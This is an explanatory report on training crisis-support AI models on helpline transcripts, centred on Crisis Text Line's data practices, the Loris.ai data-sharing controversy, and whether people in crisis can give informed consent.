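# Training crisis-support models on helpline transcripts: consent, data quality and evidence

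## What does a crisis helpline record, and what could a model do with it?

A crisis helpline is a service that people in acute distress can phone, text or message, usually for free and at any hour, to reach a trained listener, called a counsellor. On many lines, counsellors are volunteers without a clinical licence. Helplines began by phone, and calls leave little record unless someone records them or takes notes, but text conversations automatically produce a transcript. Helplines now hold millions of these transcripts. They and their partners have used them to train software that ranks incoming messages by urgency, labels problems, or plays the caller so that volunteers can practise. Some plans would have software answer the person in distress.

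Crisis Text Line (2026), a nonprofit that people in the United States reach by texting 741741, counts more than 12 million conversations in the country since its launch in 2013. It had 1,500,432 in 2025, according to its *2025 National Mental Health Insights* (2026). *Response From Crisis Text Line*, by its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), gives an earlier total of nearly 10 million conversations containing nearly 300 million messages, or about 30 messages per conversation. Kids Help Phone, Canada's national line for young people, had more than 273,000 text conversations in 2025, 30% more than the year before, according to its announcement *$3.2M Funding Secures AI-Powered Future for Youth Mental Health* (2026). The British text line Shout had reached nearly 2.5 million conversations by April 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away*. The US national crisis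 line, 988, is busier than any of these but works mostly by phone. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* lists 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats among the line's 23.3 million contacts since July 2022.

Much of this material exists nowhere else. Of the young people who texted Kids Help Phone in 2025, 78% said they had shared something they had never told anyone else. Many of the people seeking help are children. Of those who answered Crisis Text Line's optional survey in 2025, 42.5% were 17 or younger.

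### One conversation, from first message to survey

Crisis Text Line describes its procedure in enough detail to follow a single conversation through it. Leah, an invented help-seeker, is seventeen and has never contacted a helpline before. At 11:40 p.m. she texts 741741 that she can't do this any more.

Crisis Text Line automatically sends Leah two replies, as it explains in its guide *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor*. In one, it tells her that a volunteer will join her and links to the terms of service. In the other, it asks what is on her mind. Leah doesn't open the link, but Crisis Text Line still treats her as having agreed because she started a conversation, according to its *Privacy Policy* (last updated in April 2026).

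She sends two more messages, one of them about wanting to die, and joins a queue. Software analyses her opening messages and may move her up the queue, a step known as triage. The first version, in 2013, was a list of 50 words, including "die" and "cut", that staff had chosen mostly on instinct, according to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. Crisis Text Line's *Texting FAQs* says the wait is usually under five minutes, but longer at busy times.

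The volunteer who takes Leah's conversation introduces himself, asks what happened and mostly listens. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the organisation's board, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that supervisors review conversations as they happen and give feedback later. Because Leah mentioned dying, the volunteer has to find out whether she is thinking of suicide, has a specific plan, has access to the means and intends to act within 24 hours. If all four are true, she is at imminent risk.

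Leah has the thoughts and part of a plan, but she doesn't intend to act on them tonight. So the two of them work out a safety plan, a short, practical list of what she will do when the thoughts come back, and put her sister's number in it.

If she had answered yes four times and been unwilling or unable to plan for her own safety, the volunteer would have contacted emergency services, and Crisis Text Line could have passed on her phone number and whatever else it knew. Saying that you feel suicidal does not by itself lead to such a call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of research on such services, describes much the same threshold for text-based helplines generally. In 2025, 725,971 people texted the 741741 number and there were 4,575 emergency interventions, or about six for every thousand texters.

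After forty minutes Leah says she is calmer, and the conversation ends. The volunteer fills in a short report, ticking the issues that came up (suicide, relationships) and noting any service he referred her to. Leah gets a link to an optional survey and ignores it. *Understanding Rural America*, a Crisis Text Line report (Upton, Costigan and colleagues, 2026), gives the survey's response rate as about 13%.

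### What stays in the record

| Stage | What the helpline may keep | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Phone number, mobile carrier, IP address, date and time | Name and address, unless she gives them |
| Triage | The opening messages that the software ranked | How much danger she was really in |
| Conversation | Every message in both directions, with times | Tone of voice, and whatever she chose to leave out |
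| Risk questions and safety plan | Her answers and the plan, as part of the transcript | Whether the answers were true and whether she used the plan |
| Volunteer's report | Issue tags and referrals | Her own view of what the problem was |
| Survey | Age, gender, ethnicity, whether the conversation helped | The same facts about everyone who skipped it |

Some of these entries are more reliable than others. Volunteers tag issues after about 95% of conversations, according to a slide presentation by Crisis Text Line (2023), but the tags are one volunteer's judgement, made from a fixed list. Location is a guess from the first six digits of the phone number. Upton and colleagues report that the guess is right 86% of the time for the state and 70% for the metropolitan area. Crisis Text Line keeps identifiable data for up to seven years and de-identified data indefinitely. Under its *Volunteer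 Terms of Service & Privacy Policy*, it also keeps a record of the conversations each volunteer takes, so a transcript is data about the volunteer as well as the texter.

The biggest gap in the record is what happens after the conversation ends. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, an early study of text counselling, judged whether a conversation had gone well by one follow-up question, which asked whether the person now felt better, the same or worse. The answer covers only the next few minutes. Crisis Text Line may ask permission to get back in touch, but the routine record doesn't show whether the texter slept, saw a doctor, hurt themselves or was alive a month later. If they never text again, they may have recovered, changed their number, given up on the service or died, and the data look the same in all four cases.

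Other helplines keep different records. Talk Suicide Canada, the forerunner of that country's 9-8-8 line, stored transcripts along with age, gender, province, the risk assessment result and the responder's notes, according to *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel*. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* used the text and timing of messages, but Lifeline supplied no demographics. *Temperature extremes contribute to suicide-related help-seeking through multiple pathways* used counsellors' notes from Louisiana's main 988 operator, with demographic details for roughly 35% of conversations. "Helpline data" can therefore mean a person's own words or a counsellor's summary of them, and a model trained only on summaries cannot learn from the original wording.

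### Six terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) is likely to come next. It writes whole replies by repeating this prediction, and it can also sort or summarise text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, each of which slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. A general model fine-tuned on helpline transcripts therefore writes more like a counsellor or more like a help-seeker, depending on which side of the conversation the developers trained it to imitate.

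Leah contacted the helpline to get through a bad night. Using her words for any other purpose, such as training software a year later, is secondary use. Terms of service may permit that, but contractual permission is weaker than informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by a capable person who knows and understands what others propose to do. Reierson's *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024) uses this distinction to criticise Crisis Text Line's early research programme, and adds that the volunteers were also research subjects.

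De-identification means removing or replacing details that could identify a person. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme that Reierson criticised, in which Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses, emails and social media handles, and made riskier details, such as the name of a university, less specific. This makes it less likely that somebody will recognise Leah, but a handful of facts can still identify a person. An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, approves research on people. It weighs the risks to them and considers how researchers will obtain consent, or whether they may proceed without it. Crisis Text Line required outside teams to get approval from such a board, and according to Trujillo, one has also overseen its in-house research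 since 2023.

### Uses, from the furthest to the nearest

The possible uses can be ordered by how close a model's own words come to a person in crisis. From furthest to closest, they are trend statistics; triage, tagging and summaries; simulated callers; suggested replies; tests of other companies' chatbots; and automated responders. For every use, consent concerns both the people whose past conversations went into the model and the person who is typing now.

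Upton and colleagues' report is a typical example of trend statistics. The researchers analysed 425,147 de-identified conversations from rural parts of the United States. Volunteers had tagged depression or sadness in 37% of them and suicide in 26%. The researchers also used a model on part of the set to identify what people said had helped them cope. Nobody in crisis sees the output, and errors do harm slowly, by sending money or attention to the wrong place. Leah might not mind being one of 425,147, but she might mind being one of three in a small county, where she would be easier to identify.

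Triage also produces no words, but an error can delay help for somebody who may not have time to wait. boyd wrote that she had struggled with triage for years, because opening messages do not reliably show who is in most danger and the signals can be biased. She still supported it because speed matters most to a person in the middle of a suicide attempt, and she accepted that this meant using one person's data, without direct consent, to help another. The person in the queue also has little say, since the ranking happens before any human answers.

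Counsellor-assist tools, which include tagging and summaries, leave the talking to a human. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* used 5,992 text encounters from SafeUT, a crisis service covering Utah and parts of the surrounding region, whose counsellors are licensed or eligible for a licence. In live use, a counsellor could overrule a wrong label if she noticed it. A missed risk flag is worse than a missed "relationships" tag, because it can reassure a counsellor who would otherwise have asked about risk. The tool also needs the whole of the current conversation, so the current help-seeker's consent matters as much as that of the people in the old transcripts.

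A model can also play the caller so that trainees can practise on realistic scenarios and get feedback. Kids Help Phone and Toronto Metropolitan University are building such a simulator on more than 750,000 de-identified transcripts, with $3.2 million from the health foundation Wellcome. No help-seeker takes part, so a bad sentence from the model harms nobody directly, but volunteers could learn to handle callers unlike the real ones. boyd thought that using conversations to improve counsellors' training was ethical even without explicit consent, and that refusing to would be unethical. Her argument is strong when the same helpline's users benefit, but it does not settle whether a child would accept a model that imitates distressed children and might repeat a phrase the child once typed.

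With suggested replies, a model drafts a message and the counsellor sends, edits or discards it. This is about the most that boyd's rule for Crisis Text Line, "augmentation not automation", would allow. Safety depends on whether a tired volunteer reads the draft properly before sending it. Some users of Shout, which is staffed by human volunteers, already complain that conversations feel robotic, according to Mental Health Innovations' *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale*. Help-seekers may also believe that a person chose every word.

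Helplines can also help test other companies' chatbots, and such testing is needed. In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. Two months earlier, Crisis Text Line had joined the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, to help write standards for such products. It announced that it would contribute expertise and did not mention handing over transcripts. Sharing general lessons about how teenagers signal distress exposes nobody, but turning real conversations into test cases would raise a consent problem, because people's words would go to companies they never contacted. Something similar happened when Crisis Text Line shared de-identified data with the for-profit company Loris.ai,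 before the two parted in 2022. Weak tests are also a safety risk, because a chatbot that passes one may go on to answer many people.

An automated responder writes directly to the person in crisis. No counsellor checks its messages before Leah reads them, and unless the system brings in a human, nobody is there to ask the four risk questions or decide that she needs an ambulance. She would need to know, before she typed anything, that she was writing to a machine. The people whose transcripts trained it wrote to a service that promised them a human. When the idea of automating some conversations came up at a Crisis Text Line board meeting, boyd refused outright, and the organisation adopted her position.

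## How did helpline conversations reach companies and outside researchers?

From 2016, Crisis Text Line let academic researchers apply to study de-identified conversations. From January 2018, it also let Loris.ai, a for-profit company, use them to build software for customer service departments. The Loris arrangement became a public scandal in 2022 and is unusually well documented. A board member who voted for it, a former volunteer who campaigned against it and the current chief executive have published their accounts, and the nonprofit's audited finances are public.

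### A promise on a web page

From February 2016 to July 2017, Crisis Text Line invited academics to apply for data through its website. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health philanthropy, gave this pilot $962,080, according to Reierson's *Commentary*. Researchers worked in a data enclave, a secure computing environment that the nonprofit controlled. A data ethics committee of outside academics and technology experts assessed their proposals. boyd, who oversaw research for the board, wrote that the contracts explicitly prohibited re-identification because she knew removing names might not be enough.

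Crisis Text Line's application pages included a frequently asked question about whether it sold the data. Its answer was a string of refusals ending "Never ever ever." But Reierson points out that the terms of service online in June 2017 gave the organisation broad control and ownership of the data for any purpose. The contract with texters therefore already allowed it to sell the data, and it could drop its promise by editing the web page.

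By 29 July 2017, the address of the old page led to a statement of "data philosophy", the ban on commercial use had gone, and applications had closed. On 3 August, Crisis Text Line told its ethics committee that the enclave would shut on 30 September and that a closed research model would replace it. Reierson obtained emails about the closure, but he is still asking for documents that would explain why the organisation abandoned its promise.

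Outside academics have continued to use the conversations, studying the effects of Hurricane Ida and of the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, according to Trujillo, the chief executive.

### The deal with Loris

Loris was created on 16 November 2017, less than seven weeks after the enclave closed. Crisis Text Line took its shares in the company on 9 January 2018 and licensed the de-identified transcripts to Loris the next day. Nancy Lublin, a co-founder of Crisis Text Line, was chief executive of both. Reierson objects that the same person was on both sides of the deal and benefited from it.

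Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements With Supplementary Information* (2020), which cover 2018, show who owned Loris. The nonprofit held 5.3 million shares (about 62% of those issued), its chief executive, Lublin, held 700,000 (8%), and outside investors paid $2 million for 2.5 million preferred shares (29%). Lublin's shares had a total face value of $7. Crisis Text Line also kept the right to a seat on the Loris board, and Loris promised the nonprofit part of its revenue.

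boyd's account of the vote starts with the volunteers. They kept telling the board that their crisis training helped them at work and at home, and Lublin saw a business in selling something similar to companies. The board considered doing this inside Crisis Text Line but worried that it would distract from the helpline. It also needed money. Foundations kept pressing the organisation to find other income, and large technology companies sent it people in crisis without paying much, if anything, towards the cost. Billing health insurers would have excluded many texters, and what insurers really wanted, boyd wrote, was the data. Other groups offered to buy the data outright. The board refused them all.

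Some directors saw Loris as a way to reduce financial risk, since Crisis Text Line could collect dividends or sell its stake. boyd instead voted for it because she thought fewer people might need a crisis line if a company could teach many more people the skills that crisis counsellors learn. She struggled with the decision at the time, and wrote in 2022 that she would not have made it knowing what she knew by then.

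The worry about money was reasonable, though the organisation was not close to running out. In 2017 it recorded $4.6 million in income and spent $10.8 million, partly because it had counted some large multi-year gifts as income in earlier years. It ended 2017 with net assets of $20.8 million, enough for almost two years of spending at that rate. Its dependence on a few donors was a more lasting problem, and in 2018 three of them supplied 68% of its income. Donations then grew, and Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2022) record $49.1 million in contributions for 2020, against expenses of $25.8 million.

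boyd's distinction between selling the data and licensing it to Loris is harder to accept. Crisis Text Line did not take cash for a file of transcripts. But it gave a company access to them while holding shares in that company and a promise of future revenue, so it stood to earn more if the data made Loris's product better.

The product was also a poor fit for her hope of spreading empathy. Crisis Text Line said in its 2018 accounts that Loris was meant to provide real-time training software for customer service agents. By August 2021, Loris was advertising software that detected a customer's mood and composed suitable replies, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. An agent who sends a suggested reply may learn very little about handling a distressed person.

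### What Loris received, and how public it was

Crisis Text Line gave Loris de-identified conversation data, the issue tags that volunteers had added, and parts of its training materials. It listed these in a January 2022 update that the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduced. Loris had to request data each time, and Crisis Text Line decided what to release. Politico, quoted in the same fact-check, reported that this sharing could happen every few months.

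Crisis Text Line wrote in its first public defence, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, that its scrubbing software also removed city names, zip codes, web addresses and phone numbers, and that it had deliberately set the software to remove too much rather than too little. It added that Loris was the only for-profit partner to receive data of this kind. Other partners received aggregated figures like those Crisis Text Line published online.

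Some partners also paid Crisis Text Line for statistics. A premium data dashboard, updated daily, appears in its 2018 accounts alongside the counselling services it provided to communities under partnership agreements. Combined fees for the two rose from $593,554 in 2017 to $1,787,510 in 2018. The accounts give no separate figure for the dashboard, so its share could be small, and statistics expose people far less than transcripts do. Still, Crisis Text Line had begun to earn money from its data before anyone outside the organisation had heard of Loris.

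boyd wrote that the Loris agreement paralleled the one for researchers, with controlled access to scrubbed data. The researchers, however, also had to satisfy the ethics committee and an ethics review board. The ethics committee members who wrote about the research programme were apparently not consulted about Loris at all, according to Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, an editorial in the journal that had published their paper.

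Crisis Text Line has repeatedly called its relationship with Loris open and public. In March 2018 it described the company in a blog post, *What is Loris.ai?*, which said that the nonprofit was the majority shareholder, that Lublin ran both organisations, and that the nonprofit hoped Loris would pay for the helpline. The post compared the venture favourably with selling T-shirts. But it was about training and did not mention that Loris would use people's conversations. That month, Loris said on its own website that it would draw on a large body of "sentiment-rich" data from Crisis Text Line. A reader who found both pages could have worked out the arrangement, but a teenager texting the helpline would have had no reason to look for either.

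Texters received a link to the terms of service, which ran to about 50 paragraphs. *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, an opinion piece in WIRED, describes a hypothetical in which the helpline instead sends each texter a plain message saying that their conversation would help a subsidiary build customer support tools. Crisis Text Line could have tested whether people would keep texting by sending that message and counting how many left.

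### How the sharing ended

Crisis Text Line and Loris had been becoming more separate for some time. Loris hired its own chief executive, Etie Hertz, in August 2019. By the end of that year, according to Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements With Supplementary Information* (2020), Crisis Text Line no longer owned a majority of Loris and treated it as a business it influenced but did not control. Loris last accessed the data in early 2020.

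In June 2020 employees brought serious complaints about Crisis Text Line to its board. Lublin left as chief executive that month and boyd became board chair. Data practices were among the complaints, though not the main ones, and boyd oversaw three audits covering privacy and security, data governance, and ethics and bias. She chose to deal with the staff's other concerns before the Loris contract. The board froze the agreement and planned to reconsider it in 2022, under a new chief executive. When Loris asked Lublin to leave Loris's board, Crisis Text Line did not nominate a replacement. So Crisis Text Line was not sharing data with Loris when the scandal broke, but the contract remained in place and Loris could still ask for more.

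Reierson, who had volunteered from April 2020 to August 2021, was already campaigning. His petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, described the licence as non-exclusive, meaning Crisis Text Line could still license the same conversations to others. In November 2021 he also published a 13-page letter about the research programme and Loris. Neither got much attention until Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022.

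Crisis Text Line first accused Politico of having "cherry-picked" its facts, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. It also cited outside endorsements from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group that had called Crisis Text Line "a model steward of personal data", and from the 2019 paper by Pisani and colleagues on the research programme.

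Within days, EPIC disputed the use of the first endorsement. EPIC (2022) replied on 31 January that it had written those words in 2018 to support Crisis Text Line's application for access to callers' locations in emergencies, and had based them on a conversation about scrubbing data for academic research. It said it had not examined the technology or been told about Loris. EPIC also objected to the arrangement itself, arguing that commercial use of messages from people in crisis violated the intimacy of those conversations, regardless of how well the messages were scrubbed or what the terms of service allowed.

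EPIC's argument is about what the conversations were used for. Crisis Text Line had defended itself mainly by saying that nobody could be identified, and EPIC replied that this would not make the use acceptable. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, took a similar view in comments to Politico. She distinguished between using people's worst moments to help others and commercialising them, which she thought crossed an ethical line for a nonprofit. boyd's defence of using old conversations to train volunteers rests on the same distinction, and it does not easily justify using them for a retailer's complaints software.

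On the same day as EPIC's statement, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, asked Crisis Text Line to end the arrangement. Crisis Text Line announced that evening that it had done so, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The announcement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, attributed the decision to the community's concerns and did not mention Carr. The organisation added a bulleted summary to the top of its terms and promised to test better ways of obtaining consent. boyd said publicly that she had been wrong to agree to the arrangement.

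Carr went further on 22 March 2022 by asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Crisis Text Line's consent practices. Reierson attributes the request to the FCC as a whole, but the letter was from Carr alone. Trujillo and Eysenbach both reviewed the affair in early 2025, and neither mentions an FTC investigation or finding.

### Did Crisis Text Line make money?

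Trujillo writes that Crisis Text Line ultimately gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris, and that it has never made money, directly or indirectly, from information that identifies people. She discloses that she used to work at Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris, and that she never held shares in the company herself.

The limited information in the accounts is consistent with her first claim. At the end of both 2019 and 2020, Crisis Text Line listed its investment in Loris at $53. This was the face value of its 5.3 million shares, at a thousandth of a cent each, not an estimate of what a buyer would have paid. The outside investors had paid 80 cents per preferred share. At that price Crisis Text Line's stake would have been worth about $4.2 million, although preferred shares usually carry extra rights that make them worth more than ordinary ones. Loris also paid the nonprofit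 rent to sublet office space.

Trujillo writes that Crisis Text Line cut all ties with Loris in 2022, but she does not explain what happened to the shares. Even if they brought in nothing, Crisis Text Line had set up Loris partly to earn money, and texters' conversations were used for that purpose.

### What happened to the trained models?

In January 2022 Crisis Text Line asked Loris to delete the data it had received. Trujillo later wrote, in stronger terms, that Crisis Text Line required Loris to return or delete it. Neither statement covers the models Loris had already trained or includes confirmation from Loris that it had deleted anything.

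Deleting the text does not undo the training, so Loris could have complied fully with the request and still sold software shaped by the conversations. To remove their influence with confidence, it would have needed to retrain the affected models without them. boyd's account and Eysenbach's editorial don't establish whether it did.

In August 2021, Loris described intelligence drawn from nearly 200 million Crisis Text Line messages as the core of its AI, which suggests that the conversations mattered to the product. The figure is somewhat doubtful, because it is roughly the number of messages Crisis Text Line had ever received. The nonprofit had handled about 6.7 million conversations by early 2022, at roughly 30 messages each. Loris had stopped accessing data in early 2020, so it probably borrowed the nonprofit's running total for its advertising. If it did use close to the whole archive,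 it almost certainly used messages that people had sent while Crisis Text Line was promising never to allow commercial use.

Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include e-commerce and other business data. Adding new data would dilute the influence of the old conversations but might not remove it. The company raised another $12 million in April 2022, according to the business database startupim, and the analytics firm Contentsquare bought it in 2025. KMWorld's *Contentsquare to acquire Loris AI, further supporting conversation intelligence* describes a product for analysing conversations between businesses and their customers. If any part of that product still depended on training from crisis conversations, Contentsquare acquired that part in the sale.

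### The ethics advisers and the journal's correction

The second endorsement Crisis Text Line had cited was the 2019 paper, which it presented as the finding of leading academics who had spent 18 months evaluating its data sharing. The paper identified two of its authors as Crisis Text Line staff, but Reierson found that a third had also been on the staff, that two more, including Pisani, sat on the organisation's clinical advisory board, and that seven belonged to its data ethics committee. The committee reported to Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist, who was also one of the paper's authors.

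The paper also left out Loris. Its authors mentioned that Crisis Text Line had considered creating a separate company to share data for research and had decided against it. By the time they submitted the paper, Loris had been operating for months. Most of them may not have known. According to Reierson, Megan Ranney, an author and ethics committee member, told Forbes that Crisis Text Line had not informed them about its part in creating the company.

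Trujillo replies that the advisers were unpaid volunteers, that none of the paper's authors advised Loris, and that Crisis Text Line knew of no conflict of interest. She adds that the paper was about the 18-month pilot, during which Loris did not exist. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer Reierson's complaint. The paper offered other organisations a model for protecting sensitive conversations, and its readers would have wanted to know that Crisis Text Line had since licensed those conversations to a company.

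The *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published the paper, asked the corresponding author about conflicts of interest. He replied in March 2022 that the committee's academic members had received no payment and had nothing further to disclose. Eysenbach, the journal's editor-in-chief, saw no evidence of wrongdoing that would justify a retraction or a formal expression of concern. The journal did publish a correction describing the authors' relationships with both organisations in more detail. It also published Reierson's commentary and the authors' response.

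Eysenbach still regards the ethics committee as exemplary and treats Loris as a separate matter. He writes that events after the paper's publication had somewhat tainted it. But Crisis Text Line had licensed the data a year before the paper appeared in January 2019, and only the publicity came later. He is right that the paper's advice on academic sharing could be sound whatever Crisis Text Line did with Loris. The case gives less support to the idea that an ethics committee is a safeguard, since this one had no say in the organisation's most contentious decision about its data.

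### Shout and its American software supplier

The scandal also raised questions in Britain, because Shout runs on Crisis Text Line's software. When one helpline supplies another's technology, conversations can reach the supplier without any research project or commercial licence.

Shout told the BBC that it shared only thoroughly anonymised data with Crisis Text Line, that it kept its own data on secure servers in London, and that none of it had gone to Loris. It said a strict agreement allowed Crisis Text Line to use the data only to provide and improve the platform, which Shout licenses free of charge. Crisis Text Line confirmed that the Loris arrangement had involved only American data and had not affected British users.

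These assurances are specific and consistent with each other, but they come from the two organisations themselves. The permission to "improve" the platform needs scrutiny because it could plausibly cover training the software that ranks incoming messages. A British texter might well accept that, because better ranking would help the next person in Shout's queue. But it would still be a secondary use, by a foreign organisation the texter may never have heard of.

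More helplines may soon have to decide whether a software supplier can use their transcripts. In August 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it had acquired Aselo, an open-source contact centre platform that the nonprofit Tech Matters developed with child helplines around the world. Crisis Text Line wants to become a technology partner to crisis helplines worldwide. Supplying software does not by itself give it access to a helpline's transcripts, so each helpline will have to settle in its contract what Crisis Text Line may see and whether it may train models on that data.

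People who texted Crisis Text Line could ask it to delete their data by sending a codeword, now "DELETE", but they had to know it existed. boyd doubted that anyone in crisis would read the terms and relied on counsellors to explain the codeword to those who asked. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Recipient | What it received | Purpose | What people were told | Withdrawal or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
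| Academic researchers, from 2016 | De-identified Crisis Text Line conversations in a controlled environment | Research that could help texters, counsellors or other services | A link to the terms; until mid-2017, a web page also ruled out commercial use | Deletion by codeword; contracts banned re-identification |
| Loris.ai, 2018 to early 2020 | De-identified Crisis Text Line conversations, issue tags and some training materials | Customer service software | A link to terms of about 50 paragraphs; a 2018 blog post announced the company but not its use of conversations | Deletion by codeword; texters had to accept the terms to use the service |
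| Crisis Text Line, as Shout's software supplier | Anonymised data from Shout | Providing and improving Shout's platform | In 2022, Shout said publicly that no data had gone to Loris | A data transfer agreement restricts use to the platform |

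## Can a person in crisis consent to this use?

To give informed consent, a person must receive the relevant facts, understand them, be capable of deciding, decide freely and be able to withdraw later. A texter who gets a policy link while waiting for help rarely meets all five conditions. Using her words later may still be acceptable, since ethics boards often allow research on old records without consent, but the helpline needs a justification other than her supposed agreement.

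### Five conditions and one link

Crisis Text Line's privacy policy of 17 April 2026 is about 2,840 words long, or roughly 12 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The wait for a volunteer is usually under five minutes, so a texter who tried to read it all would probably still be reading when the conversation began. The terms of service are a separate document. The policy opens with a summary of about 270 words, and Trujillo argues that its plain-language bullets let texters quickly understand what happens to their data.

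The summary is easy to read, but the permission it describes is broad. Crisis Text Line may share anonymised data with researchers, partners or the public to inform public health, to improve or publicise the service, or "for any other reasons". The full text lets it share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". That could cover a suicide study, a customer service product or a chatbot, and texters can't weigh purposes they haven't been told about. Crisis Text Line mentions automated processes for triage, but not training models on transcripts.

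The timing is also odd, because starting a conversation counts as agreement. Leah, the fictional seventeen-year-old, had agreed before the automatic reply gave her anything to read.

Leah could find the page easy to read without understanding that an "anonymized" transcript still contains her own sentences, and that somebody might use them to build software. Nobody checks whether she understands this. Clinical researchers can ask participants to explain a study in their own words, but a helpline can hardly ask that of somebody who has just written that she wants to die.

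Capacity varies more from person to person. Counsellors depend on texters' ability to make decisions whenever they work out a safety plan together, and somebody upset about an exam can answer a simple question about data. Reierson, the former volunteer who campaigned against the Loris deal, therefore goes too far in describing people in crisis as probably incapable of protecting their own interests. But capacity also depends on the decision. Leah may be able to decide that she wants help and still be in no state to consider what a company might build from her words in three years' time. Other texters are drunk or have taken an overdose. The helpline can't tell from an opening message what state a texter is in, and under the policy they all agree in the same way.

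The choice is also not very free. Trujillo writes that texters "must consent to the policy to use the service", so a person who objects to later uses has to give up the helpline as well. She could phone another line, but not if someone in the next room might overhear. Crisis Text Line needs to store a conversation to run it, but it doesn't need to share the transcript afterwards and could ask about that separately. It already asks permission before publishing a comment from survey feedback, even with identifying details removed. A de-identified transcript is longer and usually more revealing, but the policy doesn't provide for asking permission to share it.

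Crisis Text Line comes closest to meeting the withdrawal condition. A texter can send DELETE through the service she originally used, confirm the request, and have her identifying data and transcripts removed. The organisation may refuse if deletion would take unreasonable technical effort or conflict with a legal obligation, among other reasons. It also can't take back de-identified data that it has already shared. Leah would have to remember the codeword and send it before the organisation shared her data.

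### The argument in the medical journal

Reierson's published exchange with the researchers who had advised Crisis Text Line addresses most of this question. His *Commentary* starts from the premise that accepting terms of service is not consent to research. He adds that people in an active crisis are vulnerable, that volunteers are research subjects too, that studies of children need stricter rules, and that consent forms commonly disclose possible commercial use. From these points he concludes that texters were misled, and that ethics boards asked to waive consent had apparently been misled about how the data would be used. His complaint is mainly ethical, and he accepts that the law does not generally require consent for research on data held by a private organisation and that boards may waive it for de-identified data.

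In their *Authors' Reply* of January 2025, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues concede that the terms could have explained research more simply. At the time, they thought the terms were a suitable way to tell users "in an unobtrusive way", a phrase from their own 2019 guidelines, that selected researchers would see anonymised data. Telling people unobtrusively is quite different from getting their informed consent, because they can't make a decision about something they haven't noticed.

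Their main defence is that a university ethics board had to review every project, including the adequacy of consent and the protection of minors. They also point out that boards often don't count the analysis of data without identifiers as human subjects research. The second point weakens the first, because a board that decides a project falls outside its definition may never consider consent or the protection of minors. Pisani and colleagues accepted 20 of more than 100 applications during the pilot. How well texters were protected depended on how the boards handled those 20, which neither Reierson nor the reply reports.

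The two sides disagree less about commercial use than it seems. The pilot's rules excluded projects that targeted for-profit ventures or planned to make money from their results, so Loris could not have qualified. The journal's *Correction* (2024) established that two of the paper's authors, both leaders at Crisis Text Line, knew about the Loris licence when they submitted the paper, but the outside advisers did not.

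Eysenbach, the journal's editor, agrees with Reierson that a link isn't necessarily informed consent. He also agrees with the researchers that consent is ideal but that ethics boards routinely waive it for de-identified data. However, he notes that many companies have no ethics board and that the risk of re-identification is often unknown. He also reports the argument that people who use free services implicitly accept data mining in return. This may be plausible for a social network, but it assumes that users could comfortably have refused, which someone in crisis may not be able to do.

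Eysenbach more usefully distinguishes commercial use from research. Studies in his journal found that people generally distrust technology and pharmaceutical companies with health data more than they distrust research. A review board's reasons for waiving consent to a suicide study therefore don't automatically apply to a commercial product.

boyd, the former board member, takes a position between the two camps. She wrote that "A ToS is not consent", meaning terms of service, and had generally opposed research on people's private data trails. She made an exception for the helpline because what it learned from one texter could help another. She compared this with calling emergency services for somebody at imminent risk who hasn't agreed to it, where other values also outweigh consent. The comparison is weak in one respect. An ambulance helps the person whose wishes the helpline overrides,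 and it can't wait. Training a model helps other people, and it usually can wait until somebody has asked.

### Does helping the next person justify it?

boyd's argument about the next person is strongest for counsellor training, because it is hard to learn how real conversations go wrong without looking at any. In a 2015 talk that Eysenbach quotes, Nancy Lublin, then the chief executive, said that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" together were a 99 percent match for cutting. Software could then suggest questions for the counsellor to ask.

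In her other, less comfortable example, Lublin said that "sex", "oral" and "Mormon" together meant that the texter was questioning whether they were gay. A teenager who used those words might not have said they were questioning yet, or might not be questioning at all. Even in this best case, the duty to learn from past conversations doesn't justify every use of them. Teaching volunteers a general lesson is easier to defend than letting a simulated caller repeat one child's story.

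Academic research has slower and less certain benefits. boyd required that projects help texters, counsellors or other services, and not merely satisfy a researcher's curiosity. Research without individual consent can be reasonable if it meets that condition, has outside review and gives texters a real chance to withdraw. The case for it is weaker when totals would answer the question as well as people's actual words.

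The argument fails for a customer service product, because the people it helps next are shoppers with complaints, and the company could train on its own customers' conversations. Crisis Text Line hoped Loris would help pay for the helpline, so texters might have benefited indirectly. That was a reason to ask for their permission, which some might have given.

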